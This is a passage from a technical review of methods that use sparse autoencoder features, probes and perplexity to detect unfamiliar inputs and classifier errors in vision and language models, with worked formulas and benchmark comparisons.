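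Suppose only four features matter at one layer: green stripes, food, seeds and plastic. Photos of watermelons average 2, 2, 1 and 0 on these features. A new watermelon photo with values of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0 has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to that average. A photo of a beach ball misclassified as a watermelon has values of 2, 0, 0 and 2, which give a similarity of 0.47. At an earlier layer, where most features concern colour and texture, the ball's similarity might be 0.90, which would raise its average across the two layers to 0.69. Doubling all the ball's values would not change its similarity, because cosine similarity depends only on the proportions between values. Cosine similarity worked better overall than the other distance measures that Karmacharya and colleagues tried.

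They compared SAID with seven established detectors on eight sets of images from outside ImageNet's categories. AUROC is given here as a percentage, so guessing scores 50:

| Test images | SAID, vision transformer | Best other detector | SAID, ResNet-50 | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight sets | 92.4 | 89.4 | 89.6 | 89.3 |
| SSB-Hard (categories close to ImageNet's) | 72.6 | 72.6 | 64.3 | 72.5 |
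| NINCO (also close) | 87.3 | 87.2 | 78.4 | 81.9 |
| Textures | 95.3 | 92.5 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.6 | 94.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

SAID's lead on the vision transformer comes mostly from images that look nothing like ordinary photos. It scores above 98 on three of the eight sets: handwritten digits, small grey pictures of clothing, and chest X-rays. On the four sets of ordinary photos, it averages 87.3, against 87.0 for a variant of the Mahalanobis distance (the d² measure given earlier). SSB-Hard is closest to the beach ball problem, because its images resemble the familiar categories. At the threshold used for FPR95, SAID accepts 84% of them as familiar.

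Some of SAID's advantage comes from using several layers instead of only the last one. Textures and corrupted photos stood out most at earlier layers, while NINCO images stood out most at the last. Karmacharya and colleagues found that adding the earlier layers improved SAID on every dataset. Adding them also helped a much simpler method that measures the distance to the nearest training images, and its relative gain was larger than SAID's. SAID still scored higher, and it needs far less storage because it keeps only one average per class and layer.

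These benchmarks test how well a detector separates unfamiliar images from ordinary ones, which is different from catching errors. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) report in *Sparsity as a Key* that a vision transformer of this type is 81.14% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photos. The model gets the other 18.86% wrong, but the scoring still treats them as images to accept. A perfect error detector that gave every wrong answer a 1 and every right answer a 0 would rank an unfamiliar image above an ordinary photo in 81.14% of pairs and tie in the rest. Ties count half, so its AUROC would be about 90.6, which is below SAID's average. A detector can therefore beat perfect error detection on these benchmarks by accepting the model's mistakes on ordinary photos.

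### How unfamiliar images get familiar labels

Oh, Shin and Kim's own experiments come closer to showing what a misfire looks like inside a network. They trained an SAE on the final summary that a vision transformer makes of each image, and listed the features most active on average for each class. Some nature photos from outside ImageNet, which the transformer had labelled "plant pot", clearly activated the main plant-pot features but barely activated those of an unrelated class, rosehip. The same pattern held across classes and datasets. An unfamiliar image gets a particular label because it partly activates that label's features.

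The unfamiliar images did not activate those features as strongly as real members of the class did, and they spread their activity more evenly. Oh and colleagues turn the second difference into a score. Let Q_i be the share of a class's average activity that belongs to its i-th main feature, and P_i the same share for the new image. The score is

Σ P_i log(P_i / Q_i),

which is zero when the shares are equal. Take a class whose three main features have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. An image with shares of 55%, 33% and 12% scores about 0.005, while one with 40%, 30% and 30% scores 0.17. On the five standard test sets, this method had the lowest average FPR95 of the detectors compared, at 41.0%. Its AUROC of 87.3 was slightly behind the best, 87.6.

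The signature is weaker when the unfamiliar image closely resembles the class. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, report that images from nearby categories activate the features of their predicted class in much the same way as real members of that class, which is consistent with the weak results on SSB-Hard. Some of the difficulty may be inherent in the approach. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a classifier trained only to distinguish between its own categories is the wrong tool for recognising inputs from outside them.

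Shin and Kim's remedy, PLUS, looks for subtler deviations. It takes the 16 most active SAE features for each class and computes the Mahalanobis distance using only their directions. Adding this signal to 18 existing detectors on seven networks improved AUROC on nearby categories in all 126 combinations. The gains were modest for detectors that were already good, and one of the strongest rose from 79.9 to 81.1 on the vision transformer.

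PLUS does not depend on interpretable features, and Shin and Kim do not claim that its features are interpretable. When they replaced the SAE directions with ones from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, the average score over the seven networks was 79.70, compared with 79.73 for the SAE version. Random SAE features gave no gain. The improvement depended on comparing the image with its own class along directions relevant to that class.

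Karmacharya and colleagues tested whether the features make sense to a reader. GPT-5.5 labelled each feature based on the training photos that activated it most. For each new image, it then judged whether the labels of the three most active features at each layer could apply. The new images were 200 ordinary photos, 200 from unfamiliar categories and 200 with covariate shift. Labels fitted the ordinary photos more often than the other images at every layer, and the gap was wider in later layers.

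This could mean that networks apply concepts less accurately to unfamiliar images, but the labels may also be inaccurate. For example, GPT-5.5 may label a feature "zebras" when it responds to any curved stripes, so the label is wrong when a striped beetle activates the feature. The test also compares ordinary images with unfamiliar ones, rather than correct answers with incorrect ones, so it does not show that a mismatched label predicts an error.

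### Pushing an image towards its predicted class

*When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) develops CAPS, a method for medical images that changes the activations instead of just reading them. For each class, CAPS takes the 20 SAE features with the highest average values, adds up the features' directions and scales the sum to length 1 to get a concept vector v. When the model assigns a new image to a class, CAPS adds a small multiple of that class's vector, βv, to the image's final-layer activations h and measures how much the model's score for the class changes. CAPS treats a large change as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

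One might expect an unfamiliar image to respond less to its supposed class. The reason it responds more is that vision transformers normalise the activations before computing the class score ℓ. Normalisation subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their spread σ, which fixes their overall length. For a small push, the change in the score is approximately

Δℓ ≈ β wᵀ J(h) v,

where w holds the weights for the class and J(h) is the matrix of derivatives of the normalisation step. Filling in those derivatives, for a v whose entries average zero, gives

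Δℓ ≈ (β/σ) [w·v − (w·u)(v·u)],

where u is the normalised list of activations scaled to length 1. The product on the right is large when the activations already point along the concept vector, and it cancels much of the push.

In the simplest case, w equals v, and the bracket becomes 1 − (v·u)². An ordinary member of the class might have v·u = 0.9, which gives 0.19. An unfamiliar image with v·u = 0.3 gives 0.91, so the same push changes its score almost five times as much. This example assumes that familiar images align better with the concept vectors than unfamiliar ones do, which Chhetri and colleagues found to be true in their data.

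The formula also shows that CAPS is a weaker causal test than it might seem. After the final layer, only the normalisation and one weighted sum remain, so the size of the change mostly reflects how well the image already matches the class. The size of the change also depends on σ, so two images that match the concept vector equally well will get different scores if their activations have a different spread.

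To test CAPS, Chhetri and colleagues trained models on some of the classes in three medical datasets and held out the rest, so every label the models could give a held-out image was wrong. For example, the retina model can only output "normal" or "choroidal neovascularisation" (abnormal growth of blood vessels), so it misdiagnoses any scan that shows diabetic swelling.

| Images | Held out | CAPS | Mahalanobis distance | Model's own confidence |
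|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy (Kvasir) | Everything except three healthy landmarks | 79.6 | 84.1 | 51.0 |
| Retina scans | Two eye conditions | 93.7 | 90.2 | 51.8 |
| Tissue slides | Two cancer-related tissue types | 95.3 | 93.5 | 92.2 |

The last column is the AUROC for the highest probability that the model assigns to any class. On two of the datasets it is barely above chance, so the models were about as confident in their wrong diagnoses as in their answers on familiar classes. CAPS detected many of these errors on the retina scans, but on the tissue slides it beat the next best detector by only 0.6 points.

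On Kvasir, both the Mahalanobis distance and another established detector beat CAPS. Chhetri and colleagues suspect that the SAE learned poor concepts because Kvasir has only 2,400 training images, while the other two datasets have more than 60,000 each. They had tried to compensate by training the SAE on a much larger endoscopy collection. The Kvasir results also changed noticeably with the number of features and the strength of the push, so CAPS would need careful tuning in a hospital with little data.

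Chhetri and colleagues also asked a clinician to check what the features respond to. They grouped the images that activated each feature most, then added images that the model had confidently assigned to the same class although the feature was nearly inactive. The clinician did not know which images had been added. The clinician consistently found shared signs in the main groups, such as the opening of the pylorus (the outlet of the stomach) or a reflux of bile, and picked out the added images as lacking those signs.

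These answers are unsupported in the sense used earlier, because they pair a confident label with a weak concept score. The clinician's judgement makes it less likely that the SAE missed a concept that was present, which would also have produced a weak score. But Chhetri and colleagues picked the added images because their activation was low, and only one clinician took part. The exercise shows that such failures exist in these models, but not how common they are.

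### Training on failures

Unlike the SAE methods described so far, FailSAE, from Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, learns from the model's own mistakes. It works with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the category name that matches it best. The training has three stages:

1. Train an SAE with 49,152 features on CLIP's activations for ImageNet photos.
2. Keep the SAE fixed and train a small neural network, the predictor, to tell from the 300 most active features whether CLIP's answer is correct.
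3. Train the SAE and the predictor together, so that the features become more useful for predicting failure while still reconstructing the activations.

The predictor also has to say what kind of failure it has found. Ma and colleagues distinguish mistakes on ordinary images, mistakes on corrupted images, and mistakes caused by attacks that alter an image in order to fool the model. When the task is only to separate right answers from wrong ones, FailSAE has an AUROC of 93.9 on CIFAR-10 (small images in 10 categories), 85.6 on CIFAR-100 (100 categories) and 81.4 on ImageNet:

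| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FailSAE, all three stages | 93.9 | 85.6 | 81.4 |
| Without stage 2 | 90.8 | 80.2 | 77.4 |
| Without stage 3 | 82.1 | 73.4 | 70.2 |
| Predictor on raw activations, no SAE | 77.6 | 68.2 | 64.6 |
| SuperMentor | 91.7 | 80.6 | 77.6 |
| ORCA | 85.3 | 77.3 | 60.5 |

SuperMentor, the strongest of the other methods, is a neural network that learns to predict errors from the images themselves.

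The table supports only a limited role for sparse features, although Ma and colleagues conclude from the raw-activation result that breaking the activations into such features is essential. An ordinary SAE adds about 5 points to the raw activations' score, and joint training on failures adds another 11 or 12. Stage 3 also uses a second sample of failures and lets a very large extra layer adapt to the task. A fairer comparison would train an ordinary layer of the same size on the same failures, without requiring sparsity.

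These tests do measure errors directly. A corrupted image that CLIP still labels correctly counts as correct, so the predictor cannot succeed by flagging every damaged picture. However, Ma and colleagues used different images for training and testing but the same four corruptions (speckle noise, blur, spatter and oversaturated colours) and the same two kinds of attack. If an attack nearly always works, a predictor that has learned to recognise traces of that attack will look good at predicting errors. The results don't show how well FailSAE would predict errors under other corruptions, such as fog, or a new type of attack. When three other models were used in place of the main version of CLIP, FailSAE's AUROC on ImageNet was between 70.5 and 75.0.

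*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) introduces ORCA, which instead uses concepts that people name in advance. For watermelons, these might be a striped rind, red flesh and black seeds. ORCA ranks the concepts by how strongly the image activates them and derives its confidence from the ranking, so its confidence in the label "watermelon" is lower if concepts belonging to other classes rank highest. A person can also see which concepts were missing.

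ORCA needs no examples of failures, yet it beats the version of FailSAE without stage 3 on both CIFAR datasets. This suggests that well-chosen concepts can work as well as a trained predictor on ordinary SAE features. On ImageNet, where someone has to supply suitable concepts for 1,000 categories, ORCA falls to 60.5. Attacks may also be a problem, because an attack that changes CLIP's label could change its concept scores too.

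### What changes in the features when CLIP fails

Ma and colleagues also compared which features are active when CLIP is right and when it is wrong. They call a feature class-specific if the ten images that activate it most come from few classes, and ambiguous if they come from many. Ambiguous features often concern style. Among the 1,000 features that were most often active, the balance shifted in every kind of failure:

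| CLIP's answer | Class-specific features | Ambiguous features |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 703 | 297 |
| Wrong, ordinary image | 586 | 414 |
| Wrong, corrupted image | 616 | 384 |
| Wrong, attacked image | 627 | 373 |

The largest drop, about 17%, is for ordinary images, so corruption or attacks cannot explain it. In one example with corrupted images, a feature for the underside of a triumphal arch was among the most active when CLIP recognised arches, but not when it failed to. This looks like a miss, in which the network no longer detects the details that identify the object.

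The contrast between failures and successes may partly reflect class difficulty. Failures are probably concentrated in difficult classes, which may have fewer features of their own even when CLIP classifies their images correctly. The contrast may also partly reflect the SAE's training, because Ma and colleagues trained it to separate failures from successes. Comparing right and wrong answers within each class, with an ordinary SAE, would address both concerns.

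Intervening on the features gives more direct evidence that a concept caused an error. In one case, CLIP labelled a corrupted photo of a truck "automobile". When Ma and colleagues set the features associated with automobiles to zero and rebuilt the activations, the label changed to "truck". They give only this one example and no success rate. They also tested a simpler repair, which slides a mask across an attacked image until the predictor rates CLIP's answer as likely to be correct. This corrected 81.2% of the ImageNet failures caused by attacks confined to a patch of the image. The result shows that the predictor can be used to locate the damage, but it doesn't show which concept the damage affected.

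### Whether features add to the model's own confidence

FailSAE's results do not include a comparison with plain confidence, the highest probability that the model gives to any class. This is a large gap because confidence requires no extra computation and is hard to beat at detecting ordinary mistakes. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that methods built to detect unfamiliar images consistently do worse than confidence at predicting errors.

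Their experiments suggest that one reason is that the model's confidence already contains most of the information that distance provides about class membership. When they used distance alone, measuring how far an image lies from its predicted class, instead of from the training images as a whole, raised AUROC by 5.6 points. When they combined distance with confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points.

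Measuring how unusual an image is in the directions left over after PCA removes the 512 main ones remained useful. Shin and Kim built a method called CANARY on this finding. It measures an image's distance in those leftover directions from correctly classified training images of the same class, then combines that distance with confidence. On one of their measures, CANARY matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests with shifted images.

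The improvement is small when confidence already works well. On two versions of the same vision transformer, AUROC rose by 0.42 and 0.08 points. The largest gains came on naturally difficult photos, where confident mistakes are a bigger problem. This is good evidence that activations contain some information about errors that confidence lacks. However, the leftover directions have no names, so CANARY cannot identify which concept went wrong.

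Replacing PCA with an SAE made the distance about 2 points worse. A TopK SAE selects a different set of features for each image, so two images of the same class may share few active features and end up far apart. In the experiments with PLUS, two such images shared only about 9% of the features active in either. SAID partly avoids this problem by comparing each image with a class average, but that doesn't show whether it can find errors that can't be detected from confidence.

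Confidence worked well on these ordinary mistakes but failed on two of the three medical datasets, perhaps because the errors were of different kinds. A model usually splits its probability between two categories it has learned when an input resembles both. If the right category is not among its labels, there may be no competing label to lower its confidence in the wrong one.

### Explaining uncertainty through concepts

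All the methods so far use features to decide whether to trust an answer. Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, instead start with the model's uncertainty and look for the concepts behind it. They run a classifier several times on each image while randomly switching off some of its units, and average the resulting probabilities. They then compute the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for an even split between two classes and 0.08 bits for a split of 99% to 1%.

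The method sorts the images into a certain and an uncertain group and extracts concepts from each by breaking the activations for image patches into recurring components. To find out which concepts matter, it varies the strength of each one and measures how much the estimated uncertainty changes. In one example, a classifier whose only labels were ten dog breeds labelled a white wolf "Samoyed". The explanation of the label pointed to Samoyed-like ears, face and legs, which shows why the classifier applied the wrong concept, while the explanation of the uncertainty pointed to a wolf's head, fur and legs, which should have raised doubts about the label.

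To test whether such explanations are useful, Roberts and colleagues had a classifier reject its most doubtful images from a set in which 40% came from unfamiliar categories. Taking the concepts into account gave significantly better accuracy on the remaining images than using uncertainty alone. Using only the concepts worked better at medium rejection rates but worse at high ones.

A second experiment tested how well the methods separate noisy or blurred images from images of new categories. Both kinds make a model uncertain, but only images of new categories are useful for retraining. The concept method scored 88.4 on average over six kinds of noise, compared with 79.9 for total uncertainty. Total uncertainty is a rather weak baseline for this task because it doesn't distinguish between sources of uncertainty. The concept method also had the advantage of a classifier trained to recognise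 the noise concepts, which was used in place of a person inspecting them.

Because the method starts from uncertainty, it is likely to leave confident mistakes unexplained. If the model is sure that the beach ball is a watermelon, the photo goes in the certain group. Roberts and colleagues note that the method can also underrate a concept when the model is already highly uncertain about an image, because changing that one concept may barely affect the total uncertainty.

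They also applied the method to BERT, a small language model they had trained to predict people's occupations from short biographies. Among the biographies BERT labelled "physician", the concept most closely tied to uncertainty responded to female pronouns, among other words, and was moderately correlated with gender (0.3). Removing this concept changed BERT's label for many of the professors and chiropractors it had mislabelled as physicians. It also improved a standard measure of gender bias by 0.0027, whereas correcting every false "physician" label would have improved it by 0.0069. The effect is small, but it links a particular concept to particular wrong answers, and most of the image benchmarks do not test for such a link.

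## Experiments that alter the text given to language models

Text is easy to alter without changing its meaning. "She cut the watermleon into wedges" still describes a watermelon, so if the typo lowers the watermelon score, something is wrong with either the model or the tool. Researchers can automatically make thousands of pairs of original and altered text and control how much the two differ.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used typos to test whether strange text activates more SAE features. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether a probe can still distinguish true statements from false ones when their wording changes. Both found that the model's internal state changes as the text becomes stranger. It is less clear whether either measurement could identify a particular mistake, or whether it adds anything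 to the probability the model assigns to the text, which is much simpler to measure.

### Counting features in misspelt text

Most language models have seen many typos in training, so Suresh and colleagues first trained their own model, a small version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters. Its training data was TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. They then trained an SAE for each layer and counted how many different features became active at some point in a story.

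Next they gave a growing share of the words one typo each. Each typo swapped two neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, or changed the capitalisation. The number of active features rose almost linearly with the share of words altered. When every word had a typo, the network activated nearly 30% more features at layer 6 than it did for the clean stories. Suresh and colleagues avoided TopK SAEs here because they fix the number of active features per token.

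They also tested larger models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. With typos in only 5% of the words in the questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though its written reasoning mostly suggested that it had detected the typos. They could inspect Llama's internals, and found that it too activated more features as the typos increased.

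Accuracy fell much less on MMLU-CF, a version of the exam designed to exclude questions that models may have memorised. Typos in 75% of its words lowered Llama's accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3%, less than half the loss that typos in 5% of words caused on the original exam. Perhaps some of the original loss came from typos disrupting wording that Llama had memorised.

These figures are all averages for each level of typos. They show that misspelt exams produce both more features and more wrong answers, which could happen even if the features had nothing to do with the errors. The feature count would work as a warning only if it were higher on the particular questions that Llama gets wrong, and Suresh and colleagues do not report that comparison.

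The harm from a typo depends heavily on where it falls. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, swapped letters or digits in 10% of the words in school maths problems that four open models had solved. When a swap hit a number, the answer became wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% otherwise. In a more controlled test, typos in the relevant part of a problem lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points, while typos in an irrelevant sentence of the same length lowered it by 2.5 points, a drop that could be due to chance. A feature count would presumably rise in both cases, so there is reason to doubt that it would distinguish harmful typos from harmless ones.

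Some of these errors don't involve a misused concept. If a typo changes 21 apples to 12, the model can apply every concept correctly and still get the original problem wrong. Suresh and colleagues did not alter numerals for this reason.

Newer models are also sensitive to typos. Zhu and colleagues found that keyboard typos in 10% of words lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 90.8% to 81.5%. With its reasoning mode on, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. *Brittlebench* (2026) also found large drops in commercial models, but paraphrases written by a language model did comparatively little harm. Results with typos may therefore exaggerate how sensitive models are to people rewording a question.

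### What the extra features represent

Suresh and colleagues call the extra features "spurious concepts", which would make them many small misfires. However, the researchers did not examine what the features represent, and their method does not require the features to be interpretable.

For Llama, some of the increase may come from typos adding tokens. A familiar word is often a single token, but a typo can split it into several unfamiliar ones, giving different features more opportunities to become active. In a test by Zhu and colleagues, typos in 10% of words lengthened the average maths problem from 59 to 62 tokens. Suresh and colleagues altered up to 75% of words on MMLU-CF and found about 10% more active features, which extra tokens might largely explain. One could check this by adding harmless words to the clean questions until both versions had the same number of tokens.

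This explanation does not apply to the small GPT-2, which processes text one character at a time and was tested only with typos that kept the text the same length. Its 30% increase is therefore better evidence that the strangeness of the text matters.

Even then, the extra activity may be part of how the model successfully corrects for the altered text. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, identified neurons and attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that are especially active when the input has typos. Their results suggest that these components help the model recover the intended word. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) also attributes models' resistance to noisy text partly to hidden denoising, but does not trace this to particular components.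 If a model activates 50 extra features while working out that "watermleon" means "watermelon", its feature count is high even though it applies the concept correctly.

Extra features can also accurately describe the altered text. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant word, such as "banana" or "quantum", to the end of a question. This lowered accuracy in all seven models, although the drop for one was not statistically significant. GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 60.3%, and that of the much smaller Gemma-2-2B fell from 24.4% to 15.7%. The models had to answer with a single token. When they could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant.

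Shimgekar and colleagues then examined three small models using transcoders, which are similar to SAEs. The most active feature often matched the added word. For example, "banana" activated a banana feature. This activation is correct, because the prompt contains the word. If it makes the answer worse, the problem is that the model gives weight to an irrelevant concept.

Shimgekar and colleagues also tried to measure this shift in weight by comparing the quarter of features whose activity varied most across wordings with the quarter that varied least. On easy science questions, a random word raised the activity of the variable features by 155% and their estimated influence on the answer by 55%. The rise in activity is partly a result of selecting these features for their sensitivity to wording. The rise in influence is more informative, but it did not appear consistently on their MMLU questions.

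### The SAE energy score

A simple count treats all features alike. Suresh and colleagues therefore introduced the SAE energy score, which also considers how rare each feature is and how badly the SAE reconstructs the activations:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ).

Here x stands for the activations and Dz for the SAE's reconstruction of them. The reconstruction error is divided by s, its median on the SAE's training data, so a typical error contributes about 1. In the second term, zᵢ is the strength of feature i and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which it was active. The logarithm is 1.4 for a feature active on 20% of examples and 6.9 for one active on 0.1%. Features active on more than half of the examples lower the score.

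Suppose s is 2, and the word "watermelon" gives a reconstruction error of 3. It activates a watermelon feature (p = 0.01) and a food feature (p = 0.2), each with a strength of 1. The energy score is

3/2 + 1 × 4.6 + 1 × 1.4 = 7.5.

The misspelt word gives an error of 4 and activates the same two features. It also activates two very rare ones (p = 0.001), each with a strength of 0.5. The score is now

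4/2 + 4.6 + 1.4 + 0.5 × 6.9 + 0.5 × 6.9 = 14.9.

The larger error adds only 0.5 to the score, while the two rare features add 6.9, even though they are weaker than the others.

In the small GPT-2, the average score rose with typos, but it also rose for correctly spelt text in an unfamiliar style:

| Text | Average energy score |
|---|---|
| TinyStories without typos | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
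| TinyStories with typos in half the words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

Shakespeare scores higher than stories in which half the words are misspelt. This makes sense for a model trained only on simple stories, and it confirms that the score measures how unfamiliar the text is. The result does not show whether the model misapplies any concept to Shakespeare.

Suresh and colleagues compared the energy score with two older measures on the task of telling misspelt stories from clean ones. One was the Mahalanobis distance, which also did well in the image experiments. The other was the entropy of the model's predictions. The AUROCs were:

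| Measure | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

When typos are less frequent, the energy score is clearly better than the Mahalanobis distance and correlates very little with either alternative, so it seems to measure something different. It also gave nearly the same results when Suresh and colleagues retrained the SAE from different random starting weights. This is an advantage over methods that rely on one named feature, which may be missing from a retrained SAE.

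The results were weaker for Llama. Its average score rose from 771.8 on clean stories to 858.9 when 80% of words had typos, but the scores of clean and misspelt texts overlapped more than they did for GPT-2. Suresh and colleagues think this is because Llama's training data contained many typos.

### Fine-tuning on the features

If unusual features cause errors, making those features more normal should improve the model's answers. Suresh and colleagues tested this with Spoken-SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages transcribed by speech-recognition software. The transcripts contain incorrectly transcribed words and broken grammar, and each has a clean version.

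They calculated the average SAE feature values for the clean passages at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Then they fine-tuned small additions to the earlier layers so that the noisy transcripts would produce features closer to that average. After training on 5,000 pairs, they counted how often the model's answer exactly matched the expected one:

| Passages | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
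|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy transcripts | 49.5% | 58.3% | 8.9 points |
| Clean text | 60.0% | 67.9% | 7.9 points |

The fine-tuned model does almost as well on noisy transcripts as the original model does on clean text. But fine-tuning also improved its performance on clean text, so the gap between clean and noisy passages narrowed only from 10.5 to 9.6 points. Most of the gain therefore seems largely unrelated to repairing the effects of noise. The model may, for example, have become better at giving short answers that match the expected wording. A version fine-tuned on the same passages without the SAE would help to test this, but Suresh and colleagues do not report one. They also used the technique to make Llama refuse more of the prompts that people write to get around its safety training.

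The energy score was also tested for choosing training text. When the small GPT-2 was fine-tuned on misspelt stories, those with high scores reduced its final loss by about 3% more than those with the lowest scores. Selecting by entropy or Mahalanobis distance helped less. For Llama, the benefit was minimal.

### Whether true and false statements stay apart

A model might do badly on altered text because it fails to use its internal record of what is true, or because the alteration disrupts that record. Haller and colleagues investigated the second possibility in ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained over 2,000 probes to separate true statements from false ones.

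The simplest of their four datasets, True-False, consists of plain statements about topics such as cities and animals. The other three, MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, contain exam-style questions, which Haller and colleagues paired with right and wrong answers. They altered the text in several ways:

- adding one to five typos;
- inserting stray punctuation, as often as every five characters;
- negating the statement, which reverses whether it is true;
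- changing the word order to sound like Yoda, the *Star Wars* character ("Much to learn, you still have");
- translating it into French or Spanish.

They used three methods to test whether the model classed a statement as true. They applied a linear probe and a small neural network to the activations at the last token of the statement. In the third method, P(True), they asked the model whether the statement was correct and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers.

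To put all the alterations on one scale, they used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model. For a text of N tokens u₁, …, u_N,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens)).

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4. If a typo lowers the last probability to 0.001, the perplexity rises to 20. OLMo's training data is public, so Haller and colleagues could check whether perplexity reflects familiarity. Versions of the statements with lower perplexity tended to contain more word sequences that were frequent in that data (the correlation between perplexity and frequency was −0.69).

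On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. Performance then fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as the slope of a line, where a more negative number means a faster decline:

| Dataset (Llama 3.1 8B) | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
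| TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| MMLU | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 |

Some slopes are steeper than −1, so they are not correlations, and they are mainly useful for comparing one decline with another. Comparing them across models is difficult because the same typos may raise perplexity less in a larger model, which would make the slope steeper for the same loss of AUROC. Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest slope on True-False with the neural-network probe, at −1.53. This could mean that larger models are more fragile, or it could reflect a smaller rise in perplexity.

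The declines were not universal either. With the neural-network probe, Gemma 3 4B had a slope of −0.07 on True-False and a positive slope on MMLU, and with the linear probe its slopes were zero to two decimal places on all four datasets. The flat slopes could mean that Gemma's representations are very robust, but a probe that never learned to separate the statements would also produce them. Haller and colleagues excluded Llama 3.2 1B from their comparison of model sizes for a similar reason, since its AUROC was only 0.59 to begin with.

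They also tested whether the decline was limited to questions that the model couldn't answer anyway. For the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, the neural-network probe started from a higher AUROC but had a slope of −0.67, compared with −0.53 for all questions. So a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the internal distinction between true and false will persist when the wording changes. However, Llama answered these questions in their original form, so the result doesn't show that the distinction fades while the model still answers the altered questions correctly.

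### What retraining the probe can show

When a probe trained on ordinary text fails on altered text, the model may still represent the difference between true and false, but in another direction. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a direction whose AUROC fell from almost 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions. Nobody retrained the direction on the paraphrases, so the drop alone does not show whether the model lost the information or represented it in another direction.

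Haller and colleagues avoid this problem by training a new probe on each altered version and testing it on other statements altered in the same way. Suppose a model has two activations, and the original probe reads only the first:

| Text | True statements | False statements | Original probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | works | works |
| Information has moved | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | fails | works |
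| Information is lost | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | fails | fails |

In the second row, retraining solves the problem because the new probe learns to read the other activation. The third row is a case of blurring, and the fault is in the model.

This design helps explain why an early truth probe, mentioned earlier, failed on negated statements. Models might have represented negated claims poorly, but when Haller and colleagues trained probes on negated statements, the probes did as well as on the originals. The failure was therefore due to the early probe.

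The reverse inference, from a failing retrained probe to a failing model, is less secure. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer for each probe using the original text and kept that layer for the altered versions. If the model needs more layers to process a misspelt statement, the information may appear only after the layer the probe uses. The probes also use only the last token. Yoda's word order puts a different word at the end, so the information may be available at another position.

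A retrained probe can also fail because it has too few examples. Typos affect each statement differently, which could add a lot of variation unrelated to truth. The average difference between true and false statements might be unchanged, but the probe would need more data to find it.

P(True) partly addresses these objections because it requires neither training nor a choice of layer. Its performance also declined, so the whole effect is less likely to come from the probes. However, P(True) can fail even when the information is present. Its performance dropped on negated statements, although the probes still separated them well.

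Finally, an alteration may change whether the statement is true. Random typos could turn "the war ended in 1945" into "the war ended in 1946", which is false but still labeled true. Machine translation can introduce similar errors. A model that correctly judged such a statement false would be marked wrong. Testing people on the altered statements would show how much of the decline such changes could explain.

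Together, the results make a good case that information about truth becomes harder to read from these models as text becomes stranger, but they do not establish that it disappears. Retraining can be used to study a model in general, but it requires labelled examples of each alteration, which are not available when a monitor is given a strange sentence for the first time.

### Perplexity as a simpler warning

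Both signals are most useful on text that is unusual for the model, and perplexity already measures how unusual the text is. Perplexity uses probabilities that a language model calculates anyway, so it requires no SAE, probe or labels. An internal signal would be worth the effort only if it added information that perplexity doesn't provide.

Neither paper tests whether it does. Suresh and colleagues compare the energy score with entropy, which can behave very differently from perplexity. Entropy, as usually defined, measures how spread out the model's predictions for the next token are, while perplexity depends on which token actually follows. After the letters "watermelo", a model that reads single characters should give "n" a probability close to 1, so entropy is low. If the next letter is "m" instead, perplexity rises sharply. Perplexity would probably detect typos well in a model trained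 on text without typos, and the energy score's lead over entropy doesn't show that it would outperform perplexity.

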